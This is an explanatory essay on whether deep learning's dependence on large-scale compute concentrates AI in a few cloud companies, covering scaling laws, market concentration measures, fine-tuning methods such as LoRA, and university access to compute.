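# Does deep learning's need for scale concentrate AI in large companies?

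## The argument and its premises

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's prominent AI systems, including chatbots, image generators and programming agents. Its results tend to improve as developers use more computing power, and the amount needed can cost billions of dollars. For about a decade, commentators and researchers have argued that this concentrates AI in a few companies, chiefly those like Google, Microsoft and Amazon that own vast data centres and sell access to them over the internet. Some also suspect that the industry settled on deep learning because an expensive method benefits companies that rent out computers.

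### The basic terms

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large network has many billions of them. The network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and transforms them in successive layers to produce an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text that software has cut into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It calculates a probability for every token that might come next and builds up an answer one token at a time.

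Training is the computation that sets the parameters. In *AI's Scale*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026) describes a cycle of prediction and correction in which the network predicts the next word or the content of a picture, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters according to the right answer. Most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics chips (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first built for video games, do this fast because they carry out many multiplications at once. The developer pays for training once, however many people later use the model. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost grows with every token. In the field, "compute" means both computing capacity and the number of operations a job takes.

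A cloud service lets customers use computers in the provider's data centre. Customers can rent chips by the hour and run their own software on them, or they can pay to send requests to a model that the provider runs. The usual reason for renting, according to Knowledge at Wharton, is that not every company has the capital and skills to manage a large computing platform, and renting one costs a fraction of setting one up. A company that rents out chips earns money even when a customer uses them to train a rival model, whereas a company that sells a model's answers may lose business to that rival. The few companies with data centres on the largest scale, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers.

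In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company's market position and profits from rivals. A frontier model is one of the most generally capable models that exist at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer also publishes the data and code.

### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument usually appears in fragments. Put together, it runs as follows.

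1. Deep learning performs much worse at small scale. A network with few parameters, little data and little training compute makes more errors than a big one, and researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the relation.
2. A competitive model has a high fixed cost. Its developer must pay for training, and for the experiments that precede it, before the first customer arrives.
3. Running models is cheaper for large operators. A data centre with a steady stream of requests can process many of them together and leave fewer chips idle.
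4. Few companies hold the compute.
5. Outsiders have no adequate substitute. They lack a cheaper method, a free model of similar quality, or rented chips on terms that leave them independent.

Therefore AI capability concentrates in the companies that sell it as a service.

None of these premises establishes the conclusion alone. A high fixed cost doesn't exclude anyone who can raise the money, and concentrated ownership of chips doesn't do much harm to a newcomer who can rent them at a fair price. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that outsiders have no substitute, which is also the claim that can fail in the most ways. For example, if only three companies in the world could train a frontier model and one of them published the parameters, any firm that rented enough hardware could run that model, even though it couldn't train one.

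The premises also have to stay true, because an advantage is a moat only if it lasts. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, an outsider who cannot match the leading models today may be able to do so fairly soon, though the leaders may have newer ones by then. Whether that is enough to compete depends on how much more customers will pay for the newest model.

### A side effect or a motive

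The weak version of the argument is that concentration is an unplanned side effect of the technology. Deep learning works better at larger scale, scale costs money, and so the companies with the most machines get ahead. The strong version adds that companies favour deep learning over other methods because it suits their cloud business.

Prices, market shares and test results are direct evidence about the weak version, but they provide little evidence about the strong one, which is a claim about why people made certain decisions. Either version could be true without the other. For example, companies might have backed deep learning in the hope that its need for scale would keep competitors out, and then found that it didn't.

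### Who made the argument first

Early statements of the argument concerned free software. In November 2015 Google released TensorFlow, its in-house system for building neural networks, for anyone to use free. That week, in Stratechery's *TensorFlow and Monetizing Intellectual Property*, the analyst Ben Thompson explained the release by pointing to what Google had kept. He bet that the software was the weakest of three things Google needed, and that the other two, data and the infrastructure to process it, were far harder to copy. Two months later, Donald Clark's *Deep learning just got deeper* (2016) suggested that perhaps only Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and IBM had the computing power for the big problems, and that cloud services were making AI a utility like electricity.

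Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, turned this into an economic argument in a short note on an article about the trend toward free data and algorithms. The note is undated, but the numbering of items in his newsletter *OLDaily* places it after 14 January 2016. He pointed out that computing power remains costly and is what companies like Amazon and Google "really want to sell you". They can charge more for it if the data and software cost nothing. Economists call goods that people use together, like printers and ink, complements. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Downes also saw a market advantage, since anyone can write algorithms but only a large enterprise can set up computing centres.

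That paragraph contains most of the weak version of the argument, but Downes was writing about the sale of computing power. A company that sells computing power profits from everybody's deep learning, including its competitors'. The later argument is about companies that sell the AI itself. Downes came closer to it in January 2017, when he relayed an O'Reilly article's view that difficult tasks such as language processing belong in the cloud because they need scale. He was fairly cheerful about this because it would allow light applications that call on many services as needed.

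In *Data, Compute, Labour*, Nick Srnicek (2020) argued against the habit of blaming data for monopoly in AI. He put at least as much weight on fixed capital, noting that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had spent $73.5 billion on capital expenditures in 2019. A company with more compute can run more experiments, retrain its models sooner and try ideas at sizes that smaller rivals cannot afford. He also thought that opening up data might backfire, because everyone else could end up using Amazon's servers to train on it. This is still the weak version of the argument, though Srnicek did think large companies deliberately use open-source tools to draw in developers who already know their software.

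In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, added a motive to the argument. In *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West began with the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it happens to suit the available hardware and software. Neural networks lost this lottery for a long time before they won it. Vipra and Myers West argued that large models now bring returns to cloud companies that have already invested in machines, which gives those companies "strong incentives" to keep AI large. They offered this as a reason the large-scale approach persists, and attributed its origins to a mix of factors, including datasets scraped from the web, the computing resources of big technology firms and the incentives of commercial surveillance.

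Sarah Myers West made the point more sharply in a December 2024 interview for The New Republic's *What If Tech Execs Don’t Really Need All These Data Centers?*. She said there are many ways of building AI, some of them more efficient, and that it was "not for nothing" that the industry had locked into the large-scale one while companies with cloud businesses dominated the labs. The AI Now Institute reprinted the passage on its site. Her wording leaves open why this happened. Executives may have preferred scale because it would hurt smaller competitors, or researchers with cheap access to enormous data centres may simply have pursued the ideas those centres made possible, without any strategy.

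The writer David Chapman's book *Better Without AI* is among the harshest attacks on deep learning, but the summaries cited here don't show him making the strong version of the cloud argument. The summary of *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2* (Arnold and Chapman, 2024), the audio edition of a chapter, calls neural networks "extremely expensive, poorly understood, unfixably unreliable" and several other things. It treats expense as a defect and doesn't mention cloud companies. Chapman has a different theory about motives. In the episode notes of Fluidity, the podcast that carries the audio edition, he attributes most AI research funding to the advertising industry and suggests that its main aim may be a better corporate image.

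### What would support the strong version

Google's parent company, Alphabet, certainly had a commercial interest in promoting deep learning. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google Stakes Its Future on a Piece of Software* (2017), Alphabet thought it could take cloud business from Amazon by helping companies use machine learning with TensorFlow. That hope explains why a company would promote deep-learning tools once it had them, but not why Alphabet or anyone else took up deep learning in the first place.

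Better evidence would be memos, board papers or testimony from the time of the decision in which managers gave cloud revenue as a reason to prefer deep learning to another method. The case would be much stronger if someone identified that other method and showed that it performed about as well with less compute before the companies dropped or underfunded it. Otherwise, the explanation that deep learning worked better fits the same facts. A comparison between companies could also help, because if cloud revenue influenced the choice, companies with computers to rent out should have backed deep learning earlier or more heavily than those without.

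The timeline counts against the strong version of the argument as an account of deep learning's origins. Karen Hao, in a passage quoted in ISRF's *How Do We Escape Today's AI?*, traces the dispute over whether to write knowledge into machines or have them learn it to the years after the 1956 Dartmouth gathering. That was long before anyone sold cloud computing. Neural networks later won over the field while they were still cheap enough for a graduate student to use. Their breakthrough came in 2012, when three University of Toronto researchers entered a network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. It ran on two Nvidia graphics chips in one researcher's bedroom, and MacKenzie reports that its error rate was 40 percent lower than the best conventional rival's. Until about 2014, a typical research project used no more than about eight chips.

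The rough comparison between companies does not support the strong version much either. OpenAI had no cloud business when it started in 2015, yet it pursued scale with what its co-founder Sam Altman called a "religious" level of belief. Meta, which made its money from advertising, is building a data centre in Louisiana whose footprint would cover much of Manhattan. Michael Nielsen relays a rival explanation that requires no cloud motive, from an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton argues that over 70 years, general methods that use more computation have ended up beating systems into which experts built their own knowledge.

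It is still plausible that cloud companies helped to keep AI large after it had proved successful. MacKenzie dates the exponential growth to the period when neural networks moved from universities into technology companies, which fits this narrower claim. But companies had other possible motives in that period, and MacKenzie mentions the widespread belief that the winner will take everything. In *I Know We’re in an AI Bubble Because Nobody Wants Me* (2025), Pete Warden, a former Google engineer, suspects that companies buy chips partly to signal strength, and that startups like OpenAI point to their purchases as a moat. He notes that GPUs usually run at less than half their capacity and thinks a good deal of inference could move to much cheaper machines. That seems odd if buyers care mainly about cost, but it gives little evidence of whether they want to impress investors or fill cloud capacity.

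### Five things that can concentrate

"Concentration of AI" can refer to owning the chips, training new models, running models to answer requests, using them, or keeping a profit after paying for the rest. Whoever owns the chips can decide who gets access to them. Nearly everyone may be able to use capable models even if three companies train them all.

OpenAI trained some of the world's leading models largely on machines it did not own, and its success in training did not bring early profits. Where's Your Ed At's *AI Is Too Expensive* cites a Bloomberg report of court testimony by a Microsoft executive, who put Microsoft's spending on the partnership at about $100 billion, including building infrastructure and hosting OpenAI's computing. The New Republic cites a New York Times report that OpenAI was on track to lose more than $5 billion in 2024, with expenses rising as it gained users.

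None of the five premises directly concerns earnings, so a handful of companies could own nearly all the chips and still lose money on them. Inferring high profits from a small number of suppliers requires assuming that those suppliers don't compete the profits away. The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks they do compete them away. Fortune (2026) quotes him on "price wars", alongside high operating expenses and low or even negative margins, because all the companies are building more or less the same product. The AI Now Institute doubts the demand. Its *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the build-out needs $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to become profitable.

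### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They take each company's market share in percent, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. US antitrust agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Four firms with 25% each score 4 × 25² = 2,500, while one firm with 70% and three with 10% each score 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. Both markets have four firms, but the second scores higher because squaring the shares gives extra weight to the leader. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms with the same score, which is 4 in the first market and about 1.9 in the second.

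The result depends on how one defines the market. Chips, cloud services and models each need their own calculation, and a company that keeps its chips for its own use may not appear in figures for cloud sales. The index also describes the market at a single point in time, so a market whose leader changes every few months can have the same score as one where a moat keeps the same company permanently in the lead.

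## How performance depends on training compute

Premise 1, that deep learning performs much worse at small scale, is a claim about technology, so one can check it without market data. The evidence mostly supports it, but performance falls gradually as the training budget shrinks, and there is no known point at which training stops working. Whether this loss of quality keeps anyone out of the market depends on what customers need the model to do.

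### Why flexible models need more computation

Before deep learning, experts usually chose which details a statistical model would use. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that predicts from an X-ray whether a patient has cancer. Suppose the image has a very large number of measurable details, but only 100 of them help predict cancer. Specialists can pick the details they consider important, and the program examines only those. It learns quickly and with little computation, but it stops improving if the specialists left out something that matters. A flexible model tests as many details as possible and learns from examples which ones matter. It can end up more accurate, but it needs much more data and computation.

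The same team's earlier paper, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), measured this in a simulation where only 10 of 1,000 candidate variables affected the outcome. One model was given the right 10, and another was given nine right and one wrong, as a fallible expert might choose. A flexible model that used all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations to perform as well as the first model did with 15. The researchers then added regularisation, here a penalty that pushes the weights of most variables to zero, which cut the number of observations needed to 175. With enough data, the regularised model also outperformed the one with a wrong variable. Regularisation saved far less computation than data, because the computer still had to process all 1,000 candidates. Neural networks resemble this regularised model, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that the flexibility that makes these networks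 perform well also makes them need so much computation.

They also estimated how fast training computation should grow as error falls. In standard statistical theory, error shrinks at best with the square root of the number of examples, so cutting it by a factor of k takes at least k² times as many examples. If the network's parameters grow in step with the examples, they also grow by k². Training computation is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows by at least k⁴, or 10,000 times for a tenfold cut in error. Real systems did worse on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, where computation grew with roughly the ninth power of performance (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9). Halving the error rate therefore took about 2⁹ = 512 times the computation. The fit explained only 43% of the variation between systems, so other factors also mattered considerably.

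In 2021 the team calculated that an image classifier with a 5% error rate would need 10²⁸ operations and cost $100 billion to train, though they expected researchers to find a cheaper method or give up before that. Estimates of the extra computation needed to reach that error rate varied widely. The 2020 paper put it at about 100,000 times what the best system then used, whereas a larger version of the analysis put it at 567 times, according to *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025). For comparison, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. These included models that advanced the frontier, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).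 They do a different job from an image classifier, but each took less than a hundredth of the computation in the 2021 projection.

### The scaling law

For language models, researchers can describe more precisely how error depends on scale. They measure error as "loss", which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this error over all the tokens in a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

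In 2022 a team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
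- A and a are fitted constants that describe the penalty for having too few parameters.
- B and b do the same for having too little data.

The team then trained a model called Chinchilla according to their results, and the formula took its name.

Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

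The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and repeated the fit. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made matters worse. The published constants implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected version brings the recommendation back to about 20:

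L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original Chinchilla analysis in various ways and found that its guidance still held.

Chinchilla, for example, had 70 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needed 1.4 trillion tokens, and its training took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.9 × 10²³ operations. In the corrected formula, the network-size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752. Adding the 1.8172 that no amount of scale can remove gives a loss of 1.974. A developer with a tenth of the compute who keeps the same ratio of tokens to parameters must divide both by √10, or about 3.16.

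| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Average probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 5.9 × 10²² | 22 billion | 443 billion | 2.053 | 12.8% |
| 5.9 × 10²¹ | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.173 | 11.4% |

(The last column is e to the power of minus the loss, which is a geometric average. The upper two rows extend the formula to somewhat larger models than those behind the fit.)

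A tenfold increase in compute from the smallest budget to the middle one lowers the loss by 0.12. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.08, and another would lower it by about 0.05. Each one removes roughly a third of the remaining loss above the floor of 1.8172, so halving that part takes about 50 times the compute. The returns diminish steeply but smoothly. A developer with a hundredth of Chinchilla's budget gets a model that predicts text somewhat less well, and the formula contains no minimum budget below which training isn't worth trying.

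The table also assumes that everyone uses the same method and equally good data. A developer with a better method has different constants and can beat a richer competitor who uses the old method.

### How scale became an industry commitment

On these figures, a company that already has a good model must spend ten times as much for a small improvement in prediction. MacKenzie attributes the industry's willingness to do so partly to how neural-network researchers came to understand their own history. Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet with two of his students, recalled that other methods used to work slightly better than neural networks, and that he and his colleagues blamed their algorithms. He later decided that "it was mainly a question of scale". In January 2020, OpenAI researchers tested this idea on a series of the company's language models. Prediction improved smoothly as parameters,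 data and compute increased, and the researchers saw no sign of the trend breaking down at the largest sizes.

This let managers forecast what a bigger budget would buy, which is unusual in research. In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that one could apparently spend any amount of money and get predictable gains. By then, the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s, according to estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that MacKenzie cites.

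MacKenzie objects to the word "logarithm" because it means that each equal improvement requires a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. He suggests that companies continue anyway because they believe the winner will take everything, or hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to something qualitatively new, such as artificial general intelligence. Both reasons depend on the assumption that a small measured gain can be worth much more than it looks.

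He also reports an argument by Ilya Sutskever, another of AlexNet's creators and a co-founder of OpenAI, that compute keeps growing while data does not, because "we have but one internet". In the formula, D would then stop rising. If it stopped at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 1.892, only 0.08 lower than Chinchilla's. Such a limit would help smaller developers, because the richest companies would gain little from their extra machines. But one researcher told MacKenzie that AI systems may become able to generate useful new training data. Companies could then use compute to produce data, and the richest would regain their advantage.

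### From loss to useful work

Apparently small differences in loss have gone with very large differences in what models can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. He published the losses of OpenAI's own models to support this. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) relays the figures. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of the average probability given to the right token, the whole change is from about 37% to 47%. (One can't compare these losses with those in the table above, because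 OpenAI measured them on its own code.)

Long tasks, where errors accumulate, may be part of the explanation. Suppose a job takes 200 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes it 82% of the time. Real systems can correct some of their mistakes, so the real gap is probably smaller. Still, a modest improvement in accuracy per step can make a model that usually fails at long tasks usually succeed.

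This could make revenue rise steeply with compute even though loss falls smoothly. A customer who wants working software may not want the model that fails seven times out of eight, however cheap it is, because somebody has to find and fix the failures. If the better model saves a week of an engineer's time, the customer might pay many times what the weaker one costs to run. Someone who wants a short email summarised has no reason to pay extra. So the commercial value of scale depends heavily on how many customers have hard, long tasks. The winner-takes-all belief that MacKenzie describes isn't evidence about what customers pay.

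A developer doesn't know in advance what a given improvement will be worth. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale. Developers can use scaling laws to forecast the loss a training budget will produce, but not whether a model with that loss will be able to prove a theorem or run a company's accounts.

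### Compute spent after pretraining

The Chinchilla formula describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. A "reasoning" model also uses extra compute each time it answers, because it writes out intermediate steps first.

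More compute improves results both in reinforcement learning and at the time of use. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, at different levels of compute. Using about 100 times more compute at the time of use raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute also raised the score, but only by about half as much as a tenfold increase at the time of use.

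Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, accepts that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. According to his figures, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5, a very large model, predicts text better than the reasoning model o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149.

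For a while, these newer methods seemed to have replaced scaling up pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes very little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4, apart from GPT-4.5, which used ten times more compute and was soon retired by OpenAI. The prediction losses of OpenAI's models fit that account up to the end of 2025. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning.

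Then pretraining started to improve again, and quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may have produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted it had only a small amount of test data. Raschka raises a bigger limitation for premise 1. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and he would like to see it plotted against the number of training operations. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from using more compute and how much from using compute more efficiently.

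Models with published parameters allow a more direct test of how much pretraining matters, because outsiders can measure their losses on the same text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* did this for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A linear formula using only each model's loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The results were similar whether he measured loss on web pages, code or other text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code distorted its results.

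Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of that improvement didn't depend on better prediction. Ivanov's method can't show how much of that half came from better techniques and how much from greater spending on reinforcement learning.

Whether the need for compute concentrates AI in large companies depends partly on when developers have to pay for it. They pay for pretraining and reinforcement learning before the first sale. They pay for reasoning compute each time the model answers, so a small company that has a good model can buy it one job at a time.

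### The case that the field overvalues scale

Varoquaux and colleagues argue that AI researchers give scale far too much attention, though they don't deny that it helps in some cases. As evidence, they plot performance against model size or training time in six areas, and performance levels off in each. A model that uses 0.7 gigabytes of memory does well at finding objects in photographs, and one of about a gigabyte does well at outlining organs in medical scans. On the tables of records that businesses typically keep, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and train much faster. They also cite a study of seizure outcomes in epilepsy in which logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, did as well as deep learning. For language models, they report that performance varies as much between models of similar size as between models of different sizes.

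These examples are good evidence that many useful jobs don't require scale, but weaker evidence that scale has stopped improving general-purpose models. Most of the plots concern narrow tasks with a maximum score, and a curve has to flatten as it nears the maximum. Size is also a poor measure of training compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, so two models of the same size can differ tenfold in compute if one was trained on ten times as much text. Models of equal size should therefore vary widely in performance even if compute matters a great deal.

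Results since early 2025 are also evidence against a general levelling-off in performance. The losses of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026 than before, the models began doing groundbreaking mathematics, and in Ivanov's data, models that predict text better are also more capable. These results don't address the critics' claims about spreadsheets and hospital records.

The critics may be right in another way, because much of the continued improvement may come from better methods. Mowshowitz quotes a comment from someone at METR that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. McCandlish's disclosure also suggests this, since he made it because people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need. Even so, his limit of 10²⁶ operations is about 170 times the Chinchilla budget in the table, and it covers a single training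 run and excludes the experiments before it.

Varoquaux and colleagues also offer an explanation for why AI stays large that doesn't require cloud companies to have planned it. Paper reviewers ask for large-scale experiments, university laboratories can't afford them, and researchers turn to industry for computers. This makes it harder to do work that might challenge the large-scale approach. They add that companies with ample resources have an incentive to keep things this way. That is close to the strong version of the argument, but these scientific habits would have much the same effect without that incentive.

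Better methods would weaken the link between a company's budget and its results if anyone could discover them cheaply. In 2020 Thompson and colleagues raised the possibility that finding these methods itself takes more computing power. If so, a company with many machines can try more ideas and will tend to find efficient methods first, even if the model it sells takes relatively little compute to train.

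## What can be done on a small budget

Universities and small companies routinely use deep learning, but few train a network from scratch. Most start from one that somebody else has trained, often an open-weight model, and pay only for modifying it.

### Reusing a trained network

To build an image classifier by transfer learning, a user downloads a network that has already learned to sort a large general collection of photographs. Its early layers detect lines and edges, which are useful for recognising almost anything. The user replaces the last layer, which assigns the original categories, with a new one for the categories they want. They then train the network on their own labelled pictures. This step, called fine-tuning, either changes only the new layer or makes small changes to the whole network. *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems* (Thompson, Fleming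 and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network for analysing cars that also helps with snowmobiles.

One team fitted a formula for error to 48 results from earlier research and eight from projects at clients of IBM. In the formula, error is inversely proportional to the number of training examples raised to the power 0.123 with a pretrained network, or 0.070 without one. Halving the error therefore takes about 280 times as many examples with a pretrained network (2 to the power of 1/0.123) and about 20,000 times as many without one. The 20,000 figure is very rough, because the team had too little data to estimate the effect of training from scratch accurately.

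In the paper's worked example, a company wants to sort its 51,000 pictures into two categories with 96.5% accuracy. The cheapest suitable network costs $9,611 to train, and the 149,000 additional pictures it needs cost $93,423. Computing is therefore less than a tenth of the total, which excludes the cost of engineers. Across 35 projects at IBM clients, Thompson and colleagues found no one using a newly designed network. The clients trained existing designs or fine-tuned saved copies of them, almost always on rented chips.

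### Low-rank fine-tuning

Language models are much larger than these image networks, so memory becomes a problem. In ordinary training, the computer stores each parameter along with its latest correction and running averages of earlier ones, which typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter. The smallest of the Llama models Meta released in 2023 has 6.7 billion parameters, so training it this way takes about 107 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100, a chip for data centres.

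Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a large model. When applied to Llama, it freezes the model's original weights and trains only small matrices added to them.

1. Keep all the original parameters fixed.
2. Pick one of the grids of numbers, or matrices, by which the network multiplies its data. A typical one, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers.
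3. Add two thin matrices beside it: A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Their product BA is the same shape as W, but together they hold only 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers.
4. Set B to zero, so that the model initially behaves exactly as before. For an input x, this part of the network now calculates Wx + BAx, and training changes only A and B.
5. After training, add BA to W, so that the model runs as fast as it did originally. Alternatively, store A and B in a separate file and load them when needed.

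Doing this for two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers means training 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 parameters, or 0.06% of the total. They fit in a file of about 8 megabytes. The 8 in step 3 is the rank. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires training more parameters. The method relies on the assumption that a narrow job requires only a fairly simple change.

The fixed parameters take up about 13 gigabytes, and the corrections and averages need very little space because they cover so few parameters, so the job fits on one chip, including some that Nvidia sells for gaming PCs. LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory, since every token still has to pass through all 6.7 billion parameters. For each token, it takes about four operations per parameter instead of six. Fine-tuning is cheap mainly because it uses so little text. With 10 million tokens, it takes 4 × 6.7 billion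 × 10 million = 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 11 minutes on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Training Chinchilla took about two million times as many operations.

### Small models against large ones

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. But OLMo wasn't made on a small budget. Even at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, training a network with 32 billion parameters takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, and developers now often use many more tokens than that.

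Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes a more extreme example, a network with 7 million parameters that solves the coloured-grid puzzles of a test called ARC-AGI. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in the test's first version, compared with about 16% for DeepSeek R1, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, and about 67% for Grok 4. The small network can only solve the kind of puzzle it trained on.

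For *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues took an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba and fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. The resulting model scored 57% on the AIME mathematics competition, against 45% for OpenAI's o1-preview, whose size is undisclosed. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 60% against o1-preview's 73%. A plausible explanation is that a thousand examples can teach a model to reason for longer but can't teach it much new science. The project also depended on two large companies, since Alibaba made the original model and a Google model wrote the worked solutions.

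Too few examples can also cause failure. Thompson and colleagues report three tests, each with 3,000 images, at Navtech, a company that built a tool for classifying diamonds. Error rose from 6% to 12% and then 45% as the classification became more complicated. Their formula gives about 10% for the third test (the paper has 1%, apparently by mistake). A much simpler classification at Boston Scientific, with 61,000 images, had an error of 1%.

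Small budgets seem to work best when the task is narrow, the base model already has most of the necessary knowledge, and there are enough examples for the number of distinctions the model must learn. It also helps if someone can check the answers cheaply. Long, open-ended jobs meet few of these conditions.

### Who does the research

A university group can fine-tune an existing network to count cells under a microscope, but it has a harder time finding out how to build better general models. A New York Times report carried by the Las Vegas Sun (2019) described a field of "haves and have-nots". Craig Knoblock, who ran a research institute at the University of Southern California, told the Times that universities couldn't compete with the big companies' computing resources.

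A few months later, Huber (2020) argued on the Netherlands eScience Center's blog that transfer learning had bridged this gap for a while but was ceasing to. He put the cost of the final training run of Google's chatbot Meena at about $1.5 million, more than most institutions could afford. He thought more efficient methods might let others follow, perhaps a few years behind, and he wanted public computing centres so that researchers wouldn't have to rely on companies to release their models.

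Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, measured the divide with 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated AlexNet's win in 2012 as an unexpected event that transformed AI conferences but hardly affected others, such as those on software engineering. From the papers at those other conferences, they estimated how many papers each type of organisation would have published at AI conferences if deep learning hadn't taken off. Statisticians call this a synthetic control. The differences between the actual and estimated numbers, in papers per conference per year, were:

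| Type of organisation | Difference |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies (Fortune Global 500) | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

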